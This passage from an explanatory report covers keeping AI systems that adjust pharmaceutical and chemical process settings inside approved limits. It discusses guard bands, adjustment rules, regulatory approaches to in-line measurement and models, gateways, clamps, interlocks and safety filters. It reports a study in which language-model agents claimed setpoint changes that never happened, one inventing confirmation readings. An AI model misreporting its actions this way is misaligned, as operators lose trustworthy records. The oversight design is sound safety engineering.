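If all three errors reach their maximum together, the contents will be 3.0 °C hotter than the setpoint. The highest permitted setpoint is then 80 − 3.0 = 77.0 °C.

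Independent errors seldom all reach their maximum at once, so engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(1.0² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.9 °C and a highest setpoint of 78.1 °C.

The plant adopts 77 °C because the errors in this reactor are probably not independent. An ageing thermometer may both drift and respond more slowly, and a slow thermometer makes the controller overshoot further. Overshoot is also not really a random error, because it tends to follow every large upward step. The cautious limit narrows the operating range by 1.1 °C. If that degree is valuable, the plant can recover part of it by buying a better thermometer, since halving the first error would raise the limit to 77.5 °C.

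The guard band covers errors in measurement and control but not uncertainty about the 80 °C limit itself. If the experiments show only that the side reaction speeds up sharply somewhere between 80 and 84 °C, the team should subtract the guard band from 80 °C. It should also record the longest reaction time for which the limit holds, because temperature and time interact. For a lower limit, the team should add the guard band instead of subtracting it.

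### Rules for each move

An upper limit of 77 °C still allows an AI system to swing the setpoint from 70 °C to 77 °C and back all day. An adjustment rule restricts the movement itself. These values for the reactor are illustrative:

| Part of the rule | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | At most 2 °C per move | The overshoot trials used steps of up to 2 °C |
| Rate | At most 0.5 °C per minute | The jacket can heat the tank evenly at this speed |
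| Dead band | No move if the calculated change is below 0.5 °C | The calculation is not accurate enough to justify smaller changes |
| Frequency | At most one move per hour | The effect of a move takes about an hour to appear |
| Cumulative cap | At most 4 °C of net change between engineers' reviews | Small moves can add up |

The step size and the guard band depend on each other. An overshoot of 1.5 °C measured after steps of 2 °C does not establish the overshoot after a step of 6 °C. Anyone who relaxes the step limit has to repeat the heating trials and perhaps lower the 77 °C limit.

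How often the system adjusts the process should depend on how quickly the process responds. If the system checks the result ten minutes after a move that needs an hour to take effect, it will detect little change and move again, and the combined effect will arrive later. Kramer (1990), in *Process Control From An Economic Point of View*, noted that when control actions take effect slowly, the scheme that in theory minimises variation can require excessive adjustment. He studied "damped" schemes, which penalise large moves and so make smaller ones.

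A dead band prevents the system from reacting to noise. If results scatter randomly around the target, only about three in a thousand will trigger a move when the dead band extends three standard deviations on either side. A narrower band reacts sooner to a real change but produces more needless moves. *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment*, by George Box and Alberto Luceño, covers this approach as "bounded" adjustment in a chapter on processes where each adjustment has a cost. In a medicines plant, that cost includes the labor of reviewing the record.

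The cumulative cap limits creep. Ten steps of half a degree move the reactor by 5 °C, and nobody may notice because each step looks trivial. A faulty measurement can cause this. For example, a drifting analyser may report slightly too much unreacted material every day, and the system keeps raising the temperature to correct it. When the setpoint reaches the cap, an engineer has to find out why it moved.

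### How corrections can make a good process worse

Suppose the reactor is exactly on target, and the results vary from batch to batch only through random error with variance σ². After each batch, an AI system changes the temperature to cancel some fraction λ of the deviation. Because the deviation was random, the correction makes the next batch start off target.

Let x be the offset that past corrections have left in the process, and e the random error in the current batch. The result deviates from target by x + e, and the system removes λ times that amount. The offset for the next batch is therefore:

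x(next) = (1 − λ)x − λe

After many batches, the variance of this offset settles at λσ²/(2 − λ). This is the formula that Lucas and Saccucci give for an exponentially weighted average, in which older observations count for less and less. The next batch has its own random error as well, so its total variance is:

λσ²/(2 − λ) + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − λ)

With full correction, λ = 1 and the variance doubles. With λ = 0.2, it rises by 11%.

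Suppose the specification limit is three standard deviations from the target and the errors follow a normal distribution. The process exceeds the limit about once in 740 batches if left alone, about once in 450 with λ = 0.2, and about once in 59 with full correction. Even with full correction, the setpoint might never leave the range from 68 °C to 72 °C, and every move would comply with an envelope whose upper limit is 77 °C.

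W. Edwards Deming, the American quality-control expert, made this point with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target and, after each drop, moves the funnel to compensate for the last miss. This is the second of four rules from Deming's 1986 book, reproduced in Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, and it corresponds to λ = 1. The first rule, leaving the funnel alone, is best for a stable process. Under the fourth, the person moves the funnel to wherever the last marble landed, and the marbles drift away from the target without limit. A plant does the same if it matches each batch to the previous batch instead of to the original standard.

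Deming's general statement, which covers only stable processes, was that if someone adjusts such a process to compensate for a bad or unusually good result, "the output will be worse than if he had left the process alone" (quoted in *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control*, 2001).

### When correction helps

Many processes are not stable. In *On-Line Process Control*, Kacker and Zhang (2008) even call a shifting average the natural state of manufacturing processes. When the average shifts, correction removes real error but also adds some random variation, so it is worthwhile if it removes more than it adds.

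If deposits on the tank wall cause a slow drift of 0.1σ per batch and nobody responds, the process is 3σ off target after 30 batches. With λ = 0.2, the offset levels off at an average of 0.5σ, where the corrections keep pace with the drift. The 11% rise in random variance is small compared with that benefit. Full correction would reduce the average offset to 0.1σ but double the variance, making the results worse overall.

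A new delivery of raw material may cause a sudden step instead. With λ = 0.2, about a third of the shift remains after five batches and about a tenth after ten. Full correction removes it after one batch. If the AI system receives notice of a new delivery, it could correct strongly for the first few batches and then return to a small λ.

Some disturbances partly persist, which puts them between pure noise and a permanent step. Kacker and Zhang base their method on a standard model of such disturbances, in which a fixed fraction of each random shock stays in the process and the rest disappears. If adjustments cost nothing and take effect immediately, the best value of λ is the fraction that stays. For pure noise this fraction is zero, so the best policy is not to adjust. The plant can estimate the fraction from past batches if it knows what adjustments operators made at the time.

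*Process Improvement by Feedback Adjustment Methods* (Triantafyllopoulos, Stillman and Harris) lists three common assumptions behind such methods: only one setting can compensate for the error, each change takes full effect before the next observation, and the effect of a change is known. The last assumption can be dangerous. If a one-degree change has twice the effect that the AI system assumes, an intended full correction becomes λ = 2. Each correction then overshoots the target by as much as the original error, and the swings grow as new errors arrive. An intended λ of 0.2 becomes 0.4, which raises the variance by only 25%. This is a good reason to begin with small corrections.

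The reactor's AI system can also act before the batch, by analysing the raw material and choosing 72 °C for a slow-reacting delivery. It then responds to a measured cause instead of the last result. But the analyser has errors too, and if the system corrects fully for its readings, it replaces the variation between deliveries with the analyser's error. The process improves only if that error is smaller than the variation between deliveries.

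Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, used simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, how the process responds and the costs, so a plant cannot copy λ or a dead band from another plant. It should test the adjustment rule on its own past data, including periods when nothing was wrong, and compare the results with making no adjustments.

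Good correction can hide a fault, because a system that compensates for deposits on the tank wall keeps the product on target while the deposits build up. Vander Wiel, Tucker, Faltin and Doganaksoy addressed this problem in a 1992 article on a polymer process at General Electric. They corrected the predictable part of the variation automatically, then monitored the whole system for unexpected causes that someone should remove. For the reactor, this means charting the setpoint as well as the impurity. A temperature that rises by a fraction of a degree every week is a reason to inspect the tank.

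### Small deliberate moves in a running plant

Besides responding to disturbances, a plant can change its settings to learn whether another temperature would be better. George Box proposed a way to do this during normal production in *Evolutionary Operation* (1957). He argued that a factory should produce both a product and information about how to improve it.

Under Box's scheme, operators run a simple designed experiment around the usual settings. In the reactor, they might make batches at 69 °C and 71 °C, each with a slightly shorter and a slightly longer reaction time. The changes are small, so every batch should still be good enough to sell. Operators repeat the cycle of four batches, and the plant posts the running averages on a board. When a difference is clearly larger than the noise, a committee decides whether to move the centre of the pattern, try other settings or stop.

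Because the moves are small, the method is safe but slow. After n cycles of four batches each, the estimated effect of temperature has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the batch-to-batch standard deviation. If detecting an effect means that it must be at least twice its standard error, the plant needs 16 cycles, or 64 batches, to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. A reactor that makes two batches a week would take 32 weeks.

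An AI system could run the same cycles with less paperwork, but the same arithmetic would apply. Running the cycles would have one advantage over studying old records. Operators may have raised the temperature mainly when the raw material was poor, which would make high temperatures look worse in the records than they are. If the plant runs the four settings in random order, the quality of the material no longer determines the temperature.

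Under Box's scheme, operators may routinely vary the settings within the small pattern, but the committee decides where to move the pattern next. In a medicines plant, the committee could move it only within the approved envelope. If the averages kept improving up to 77 °C, the plant would have reason to study higher temperatures in the laboratory, but it would not be allowed to try 78 °C in production.

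## Can the limits be placed on the product instead of the settings?

The reactor has an upper temperature limit because heat creates an impurity. If an instrument could measure that impurity during the reaction, the plant could limit the impurity itself and let the temperature vary. ICH Q12 allows this "performance-based approach". A company's established conditions are the parts of its licence that it must report changes to. Under this approach, they can focus on what a process step produces. The company commits to a measurement method and an acceptance limit, and may adjust the settings to keep the measurement on target. ICH mentions "feedback controls or optimisation algorithms" as ways to make these adjustments, so an AI system could make them.

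A company needs more than an analyser before it can remove its temperature limits. ICH expects the approach to build on knowledge from designed experiments. The company must also keep its equipment qualified and monitor every parameter and material property that could affect quality, including those it no longer has to report.

### An antibody culture in three versions

In another mock example, from the European Medicines Agency's annexes to Q12, cells growing in a tank produce an antibody. The example has three versions, which differ in how much the company knows about the step and how much it measures. Temperature is a critical process parameter in all three because it may affect the level of G0-F, one of the sugar structures that the cells attach to the antibody. That level is a critical quality attribute.

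In the first version, the company has not studied temperature, and published research suggests it could matter. The licence therefore restricts temperature to 37.0–38.0 °C, and the company needs the regulator's approval to change that range.

In the second version, designed experiments have shown that temperature has a low to moderate effect on G0-F. The temperature range widens to 36.0–39.0 °C, and the company can change it by notifying the regulator. The same experiments showed that another setting, which ICH calls "Input Y", has a large effect, and changing its range still requires prior approval.

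In the third version, in-line instruments measure the culture's outputs, and a model uses the results to adjust the temperature and other inputs in real time. The licence no longer commits the company to a temperature range.

| | Little studied | Studied in experiments | Measured in-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 37.0–38.0 °C; prior approval | 36.0–39.0 °C; notification | Adjusted by the model; no report |
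| Input Y | Set range; prior approval | Set range; prior approval | Adjusted by the model; no report |
| Living cells at harvest | At least 70%; notification | At least 50%; no report | At least 50%, counted in-line; notification |
| Antibody concentration | At least 4.0 g/L; notification | At least 4.0 g/L, predicted by a model; no report | At least 4.0 g/L, measured in-line; notification |
| G0-F | Tested before release | Tested before release | 2.0–5.0%, measured in-line; prior approval |
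| Microbial contamination | Set limit; prior approval | Set limit; prior approval | Set limit; prior approval |

The entries after the semicolons show what the company must do to change a range, limit or test. An AI system could move the temperature by up to 1 °C in the first version and 3 °C in the second without any report. In the third, how far it could move the temperature depends on the outputs.

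The company still watches the inputs in the third version, using multivariate statistical process control. This method compares the whole pattern of inputs with the pattern in good batches, which can reveal problems that separate limits would miss. Suppose temperature and feed rate normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If a and b are their distances from their usual values, in standard deviations, one common measure of how unusual the pair is would be:

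T² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

When both inputs are 1.5 standard deviations high, T² is about 2.4, which is unremarkable. When one is 1.5 high and the other 1.5 low, T² is 45, far above about 9.2, which normal operation exceeds 1% of the time. Each input looks ordinary by itself, but the plant has almost never run that combination.

### The proof moves to the instrument

The third company can change its settings more freely than the first two, but it has less freedom to change its measurements. The first two test the antibody for G0-F before release, so a laboratory could catch a bad batch. The third does not include G0-F in its release specification and relies on the in-line instrument as the only check, so any change to the in-line test or its range needs prior approval.

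The blender example in the same annexes shows a similar trade-off. If a laboratory method measures how evenly the powder has mixed, the company can change the method's principle by notifying the regulator. If an online near-infrared analyser measures this instead, the company no longer has to report changes in blending speed and time, but it needs prior approval to change the analyser's principle. Q12 also offers a simplified route for changing test methods, but that route excludes changes to models and multivariate methods, which would rule out most near-infrared calibrations.

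The company has to show that the instrument reads correctly at every setting the AI system might choose. It also has to show that the instrument measures a representative sample of the material, since a probe in one wall of a blender measures only the powder that passes it.

An output limit needs a guard band too. In the blender example, the relative standard deviation must be below 5%, so the standard deviation of the samples' drug content must be less than 5% of the average. Suppose the analyser takes ten independent, normally distributed readings and measures 3.0%. At 95% confidence, the true value could be as high as 4.9%. With a hundred readings, the upper bound falls to 3.4%. The plant could therefore accept a higher measured variation if it took more readings.

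### Can a model replace the measurement?

Some companies want to calculate quality from the settings, without measuring the product at that stage. In continuous tablet making, powders flow through a mixer without stopping, and a residence time distribution model describes how long material takes to pass through. If a feeder briefly delivers too much drug, the model can estimate how far the excess will spread and which tablets to discard.

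In its 2025 draft on in-process controls, FDA declined to accept such a model as the only control. It knew of no process model whose assumptions had been shown to stay valid in routine manufacturing, and no way for the manufacturer to detect when an assumption had failed. FDA gave the example of a model that assumes uniform mixing. If powder clumps on the mixer's walls, the assumption is false, but the feed rates can stay the same, so the model will still predict an even blend.

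Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Advanced manufacturing* that three industry groups objected to FDA's draft. The drug makers' association PhRMA and ISPE warned that excluding models as the main or only control could hold back new manufacturing methods well beyond continuous production. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, wanted FDA to judge models by science and risk and complained that the draft "categorically rules out" relying on them alone.

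The models can be accurate. *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing* (O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes one that predicted the drug concentration in tablets with an error of 1.4%. Another had an error below 1.5% across a wide range of steady conditions, and when conditions were changing, the measured concentration stayed within the model's confidence limits. But these results do not show whether the models would detect a rare fault. Even if a mixer ran a hundred times without clumping, the true rate of clumping could still be as high as about 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

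Industry has a better argument about the standard of proof. An analyser cannot ensure that all its assumptions hold at all times, which is FDA's objection to current models. Its window can get dirty and its calibration can drift. The case for an analyser is that it usually fails for different reasons than the model does. Clumping that misleads the model should still show in the blend, and a dirty window does not affect the feed rates the model uses. If each method misses one fault in 20 and the misses are independent, both will miss only one fault in 400.

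Parametric release is also a precedent for releasing a product without testing it. A plant can rely on the temperature, pressure and time of a sterilisation cycle instead of a sterility test. If one vial in 10,000 were contaminated, a test of 20 vials would miss the problem 99.8% of the time, so the process data are better evidence. But in sterilisation the plant measures the treatment directly and the effect of heat on microbes is well understood, whereas a mixing model has to assume something about the powder that none of its inputs may capture.

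PhRMA also argued that the draft contradicts ICH guidance, under which it said models provide "superior assurance of product quality". The 2026 edition of FDA's questions and answers on that guidance accepts that process controls, combined with defined material properties, may give greater assurance than testing the end product. This supports moving checks earlier, but it does not show that a model is enough without them.

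Some of the companies' proposals reintroduce measurement. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Stakeholders React to FDA's Push for Quality, Integrity, and Uniformity* (2025), Bristol Myers Squibb acknowledged that it could be hard to show that a model remains valid during routine manufacture. It suggested a plan for verifying the model's assumptions, supported by an analytical method that measures the tablets. The software company Aspen Technology proposed statistical checks that would trigger physical retesting when an assumption seemed to fail. These checks would detect a fault only if it affected something the plant was already measuring.

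FDA's exclusion is also narrower than the objections suggest. A company may pair its model with process monitoring instead of a material test, and may use a surrogate measurement where the science supports it. For example, the changing temperature of the air leaving a dryer can indicate how much moisture remains in the powder. FDA invites companies that want to rely more heavily on models to discuss their plans early in development.

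European regulators are more permissive. EMA's *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024) classes a residence time model with no related in-process measurement as high risk but does not exclude it. The company must submit a full validation report, including the data used to build and test the model and the conditions under which it works. EMA also wants the company to justify the disturbances it used to challenge the model, and to review periodically whether the original assumptions still hold. The review would catch gradual changes, but it could come months after powder clumped in the mixer. The company can also simulate only the disturbances that someone thought of.

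The guidance is still a draft, and the closest thing to a later response is a July 2026 review by FDA staff. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*, reported that the staff found at least 15 approved applications with process models, from eight companies, between 2012 and 2025. FDA approved 12 ahead of schedule, and the delays to the other three were unrelated to modelling. So using a model does not seem to slow approval. But the count includes models in any role, so it is not evidence that FDA would accept one as the sole control. It also leaves out companies that were deterred from applying. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, said the total was progress but "still an outlier".

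FDA has the stronger case when an AI system is choosing the settings. A model that has worked for years at 70 °C has been tested mostly at that temperature, and an optimiser may move the process to conditions where the model's assumptions have had little testing. The industry groups are right that the amount of proof required should depend on risk. A model that only helps engineers understand the process needs much less proof than one that decides which tablets reach patients.

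Combining a model with an instrument avoids much of the dispute, but the two must be independent enough to check each other. EMA's *3rd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting report* (2024) describes a dryer at the manufacturer Hovione where a near-infrared sensor and a model each estimate the remaining solvent, the sensor by measuring the powder and the model by calculating the drying from live process data. Software combines the estimates, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If their errors were independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points, the combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A disagreement of more than 1.5 points would strongly suggest that one estimate was wrong.

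Hovione also proposed a maximum acceptable uncertainty for the combined estimate. However, its software keeps adjusting the drying model to match the near-infrared readings. If the sensor slowly became biased, the model could pick up the same bias, and the two estimates would match but both be wrong. An occasional laboratory sample would provide a separate check.

### What a measured limit can miss

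Even a good instrument measures only some of the properties that matter. ICH keeps the limit on microbial contamination in all three versions of the antibody example, because a culture can have the right G0-F level and still be contaminated. In the reactor, an analyser calibrated for the known impurity might not respond to a different by-product that forms at 90 °C. A temperature limit at the edge of the studied range gives some protection against by-products that nobody knew to measure.

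Measurement delay matters most when the damage is permanent. Suppose the reactor's analyser takes 15 minutes to report, and the batch fails at 0.50% impurity. If the impurity grows by 0.02 percentage points per minute at 82 °C, another 0.30 points will form before the result arrives. The AI system would have to act at a reading of 0.20%, or lower to allow for the time the reactor takes to cool. At 77 °C, if the growth rate is 0.002 points per minute, the delay adds only 0.03 points. The guard band on the impurity therefore depends on the temperature, and a temperature limit keeps the guard band small.

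A biased sensor is more dangerous when its readings are used to control the process. In the antibody culture, suppose the target for G0-F is 3.5% and the sensor suddenly starts to read two percentage points low. With fixed settings, the reading drops to 1.5%, below the lower limit of 2.0%, and someone investigates. With automatic correction, the model changes the inputs until the reading returns to 3.5%, which puts the true value at 5.5%, above the upper limit of 5.0%. The only visible sign of trouble may be that the inputs have moved to unusual values for no apparent reason.

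An optimiser can also favour settings where sensor error makes the product look better than it is. Suppose it compares 100 combinations of temperature and time that all give the same true impurity. The analyser's calibration is off by a different random amount at each combination, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The optimiser will choose the combination with the lowest reading, which on average will be about 0.10 points below the true value. With only ten combinations, the average error is about 0.06 points. Averaging repeated readings does not help if the calibration error is the same each time. Engineers could check the chosen setting with a different method, and confine the search to conditions where they have tested the analyser.

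### When to limit both

An output limit can provide most of the control when the instrument directly measures the property that matters, works across the full range of settings, and responds while the material can still be corrected. Powder blending nearly meets these conditions, but in the performance-based version of its blender example, ICH still keeps established conditions on the mixing principle and the drug's particle size.

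Limits on both inputs and outputs are justified if any of these conditions is missing, or if the setting can endanger people or equipment regardless of product quality. The reactor needs both because its impurity is permanent, its analyser is slow and overheating could start a runaway reaction. Its owner could keep 77 °C as the highest setpoint and add a limit on the measured impurity.

The temperature limit may not need to be an established condition. If the regulator accepts the impurity measurement as the main assurance of quality, the company may be able to manage the temperature limit within its own quality system, though it should not drop the limit altogether. For finished medicines, FDA's condition that the quality unit approve the limits on adjustments in advance still applies even if the company measures the product.

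With both limits in place, the AI system may raise the temperature when a delivery of raw material reacts slowly, until either the setpoint reaches 77 °C or the impurity reaches its limit. If the reaction is still too slow at 77 °C, the system cannot raise the temperature further, even if the impurity reading is low. The plant can then run the batch for longer, if the approved reaction time allows it, or buy more consistent raw material.

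## How is an AI system kept inside the limits?

A plant needs equipment to enforce the written limits. That equipment should be separate from the AI system, because a fault in the software that chooses the settings could also keep that software from applying the limits. Plants therefore put checks between the AI system and the valves, and keep their older protections behind those checks.

### One request, from model to valve

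Suppose a slow-reacting delivery arrives and the AI system requests a rise in the reactor's setpoint from 70 °C to 72 °C. The request goes to a gateway, a separate program that stays the same when the AI model changes. In a well-designed plant, the gateway then takes seven steps:

1. It authenticates the sender. The AI system has its own account, which can write this setpoint and nothing else.
2. It checks the range. The request is below 77 °C, the highest permitted setpoint.
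3. It checks the rate. The step is no more than 2 °C, the last move was at least an hour ago, and the net change since the engineers' last review is no more than 4 °C.
4. It checks the state of the plant. The batch is in its reaction phase, the stirrer is running, the thermometer is working and no operator has taken manual control.
5. It writes 72 °C to the basic controller, which opens the steam valve and warms the tank by no more than 0.5 °C per minute.
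6. It reads the setpoint back from the controller to confirm the change.
7. It logs the request, the result of each check, and the setpoint before and after. It also logs requests that it refuses.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a similar gateway on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Agents built on large language models tried to bring its humidity or temperature into a target band by changing one setpoint. The gateway checked the range and rate, and also whether a person had recently sent the plant a command, which keeps an agent from overriding an operator.

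In 14 live runs, the gateway received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that could not be changed in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. None was refused for a value outside the permitted range, so a gateway that checked only the range would have accepted at least ten of them. The refusal rate is probably higher than it would be in a working plant, because the researchers did not tell the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. The agents still reached the target band in 12 runs.

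In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. A plant should therefore take its batch record from the gateway's log, never from the AI system's account of its actions.

When a request is too large, the gateway can refuse it or cut it to the nearest permitted value. Refusal is easier to audit, while cutting lets the process benefit from part of the requested change. If the gateway cuts a request, it must send the AI system the value it wrote. Otherwise, a system that requested 79 °C and got 77 °C could treat a good batch as evidence that 79 °C is acceptable.

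The same checks can come before a person decides. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) describes a plastic syringe production line where software compares each proposed setting with the validated and registered ranges. A proposal that passes goes either to a person for approval or straight to the machine's controller. The person doesn't have to catch values that are plainly out of range, and can concentrate on whether the proposal makes sense.

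### Requests from outside the control network

Many AI systems run on office servers or in the cloud. Connecting them to plant equipment is awkward because conventional plant automation is a closed hierarchy. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) explains that adding new technology to this hierarchy usually means modifying or replacing existing equipment and control software.

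NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has designed an architecture that leaves the core control system in place and adds a separate channel beside it. Data can flow out through this channel to optimisation software. Any request from that software to change the plant has to pass a "verification of request" before the core system accepts it. NAMUR's recommendation NE 178 covers this step. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the recommendation as detailed advice on administering and operating such systems.

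PI, an industrial communications organisation that works with NAMUR, is using its *Call for Experts* to recruit members for a new working group on verification of request. A plant that buys a gateway now should test each check itself, because suppliers may mean different things by the term.

### Clamps, interlocks and safety systems

The basic controller should hold its own copy of the 77 °C limit and apply it as a clamp to every setpoint it receives. The clamp then still works if the gateway fails or is bypassed. The AI system's account must not have permission to change the clamp.

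A clamp limits the setpoint, not the temperature. If the steam valve sticks open, the reactor's contents can pass 77 °C while the setpoint stays at 70 °C. Interlocks deal with some of these faults by blocking or forcing an action under stated conditions. For example, an interlock might shut off the steam whenever the stirrer stops, because liquid near the wall would overheat while the thermometer showed little change.

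Interlocks should apply to people and software alike. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors. The machine's server enforces the interlocks on the same path that the operators' panels use, so any action blocked for an operator is also blocked for the agent. This avoids a second set of rules that could fall out of date. But some process rules, including limits on how fast the power may rise, were project policy rather than interlocks. The researchers had not tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

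An independent safety system backs up all this, and in the reactor it might cut off the heat at 90 °C. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires the plant's owner to work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, then show that the equipment is reliable enough. At safety integrity level 1, the function may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. The range is one in 100 to one in 1,000 at level 2, and one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 at level 3.

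The standard also lets the owner credit a protective function in the basic control system with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. The gateway and the clamp are useful for protecting quality, but this limit means they cannot replace the safety system.

An AI system can weaken this protection without changing it, by making the reactor need it more often. Suppose the 90 °C cut-off fails once in 500 demands, and the reactor used to reach 90 °C once in 20 years. The cut-off would then fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the AI system runs the reactor hotter, and faults now carry it to 90 °C once every two years, the cut-off would fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. Safety engineers should check their assumed demand rate before the AI system starts, even if every setpoint it may choose was already permitted.

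### Predictive control with limits

The gateway judges a request after the AI system has made it. Constrained predictive control, which refineries and chemical plants have used for decades, includes the limits in the choice itself. The controller uses a model to predict the temperature T over the next N steps, and searches for the series of moves u that minimises

Σ [(Tₖ − T\*)² + w·uₖ²]

subject to

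Tₖ₊₁ = model(Tₖ, uₖ), Tₖ ≤ 77 and |uₖ| ≤ 2

T\* is the best temperature for the batch, and w is a penalty on movement. The controller makes only the first move, then measures the temperature and repeats the calculation.

Prediction matters because heat from the jacket takes time to reach the contents. Suppose the contents are at 75 °C, which is 2 °C below the limit, and the jacket already holds enough heat to warm them by another 1 °C. A controller that used only the current temperature would calculate 2 °C of room, but a predictive controller would calculate only 1 °C.

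Many of these controllers treat some limits as soft. If no series of moves satisfies every limit, perhaps because the tank is already too hot, the calculation has no solution and the controller has no instruction to send. Engineers avoid this by adding a slack variable, which lets the controller exceed a limit at a large penalty in the calculation. This is sensible, but a soft limit is weaker than the one the quality unit approved. Plant staff need to know which limits are soft and should back each one with a hard clamp.

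### Safety filters

A safety filter uses similar mathematics to make the smallest change to the AI system's proposed move that keeps the plant within its limits. The proof of safety depends only on the filter and its model of the plant, so it holds even if the AI model is opaque or badly trained.

One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, written h, which measures the remaining margin. For the reactor, it can simply be the distance from the operating limit:

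h(T) = 77 − T

The reactor is inside the limit as long as h is zero or more. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the filter prevents the margin from shrinking too quickly. If each step may use up at most a fifth of the margin, then:

h(next) ≥ 0.8 × h(now), which means ΔT ≤ 0.2(77 − T)

At 72 °C, the margin is 5 °C and the largest permitted rise is 1 °C. If the AI system requests a rise of 3 °C, the filter cuts it to 1 °C. At 76 °C, the filter would allow a rise of only 0.2 °C.

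The limit holds because a fifth of the margin can never be the whole margin. If the AI system keeps requesting the largest possible rise, the margin after n steps is 5 × 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero but never becomes negative. (The cap of 4 °C between reviews would stop the climb sooner, and this example ignores it.)

For a plant with many variables, the state x changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is what the plant does by itself and g is the effect of the control action u. The filter chooses the u closest to the AI system's proposal that satisfies

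∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α, which is zero when the margin is zero, sets how fast the margin may shrink. In the reactor, α multiplies the margin by 0.2. A larger factor makes the filter intervene later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems in which engineers set this behaviour with one parameter.

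#### When the prediction is wrong

The proof assumes that a permitted rise of 1 °C produces a rise of 1 °C. Suppose the contents can instead end each step up to 0.3 °C hotter than predicted, because the model underestimates the heat from the reaction. In the worst case the error is the same every time:

| Steps | Temperature if the prediction is right | Temperature if every step ends 0.3 °C too hot |
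|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 °C | 72.0 °C |
| 1 | 73.0 °C | 73.3 °C |
| 5 | 75.4 °C | 76.4 °C |
| 10 | 76.5 °C | 77.8 °C |
| 20 | 76.9 °C | 78.4 °C |

The temperature passes 77 °C on the seventh step and levels off at 78.5 °C. Above 77 °C the margin is negative, so the filter requires cooling. At 78.5 °C the required drop is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 °C per step, and the error of 0.3 °C per step cancels it. In general, the worst overshoot is the error per step divided by the fraction of the margin that one step may use, here 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 °C.

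This uses all of the 1.5 °C that the guard band reserves for overshoot. If the thermometer's error and drift add another 1.5 °C, the contents would be at exactly 80 °C. The guard band has no room for a second allowance, so the 0.3 °C has to include every cause of overshoot.

Random errors would do less harm. If the error at each step were independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 °C and +0.3 °C, an AI system that always requested the maximum would keep the reactor around 77 °C, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 °C. But errors in a model of reaction heat tend to persist through a batch, so engineers should plan for the worst case.

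Engineers can allow for the error by subtracting it from each permitted rise:

ΔT ≤ 0.2(77 − T) − 0.3

The temperature then stays at or below 77 °C even if every error is 0.3 °C upward. If the predictions are right, though, the reactor never goes above 75.5 °C. A more accurate model would let the reactor use some of the range between 75.5 and 77 °C.

The 0.3 °C figure must also hold once the AI system is in charge. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when different trained AI controllers ran the same kind of system, a fixed error margin was wide enough between 0.3% and 95% of the time, depending on the controller. A margin measured while the system ran one way did not predict safety once the controller had learned to run it differently. If the reactor's owner measured the error while operators held the tank near 70 °C, engineers need to measure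 it again near 77 °C.

The filter can also conflict with the adjustment rule, which blocks moves smaller than 0.5 °C. Above 74.5 °C, the filter permits only rises of less than 0.5 °C. If the gateway applies the adjustment rule after the filter, the AI system cannot raise the setpoint above 75 °C. Applying the rule to the original request avoids this problem.

#### Checking for a way back

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form for a linear model. The filter receives a proposed action û and finds the sequence u₀, u₁, … that minimises

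‖û − u₀‖²

subject to

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, with every state and action within its limits and x_N in a terminal safe set

The terminal safe set is a set of states from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. If the filter did not require the predicted trajectory to end in this set, it might allow a move that keeps the temperature below 77 °C for the next N steps but makes a later violation unavoidable.

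A simpler version, described in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback action. The filter allows the proposal if the simulation reaches a known safe state in time. Otherwise, it applies the fallback. For example, if the AI system requested 76 °C during the most energetic part of the reaction, the filter would simulate the rise followed by full cooling. If the simulated temperature peaked at 77.4 °C before the cooling took effect, the filter would reject the request, even though 76 °C is within the range.

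Both kinds of filter depend on the plant's ability to recover. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a set of states in which the available controls are always strong enough to keep the plant safe. In the reactor, staying below 80 °C is not enough if the reaction can release heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The safe set would depend on the amount of unreacted material as well as the temperature, so a filter based only on temperature would miss the danger.

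### How well filters have worked in tests

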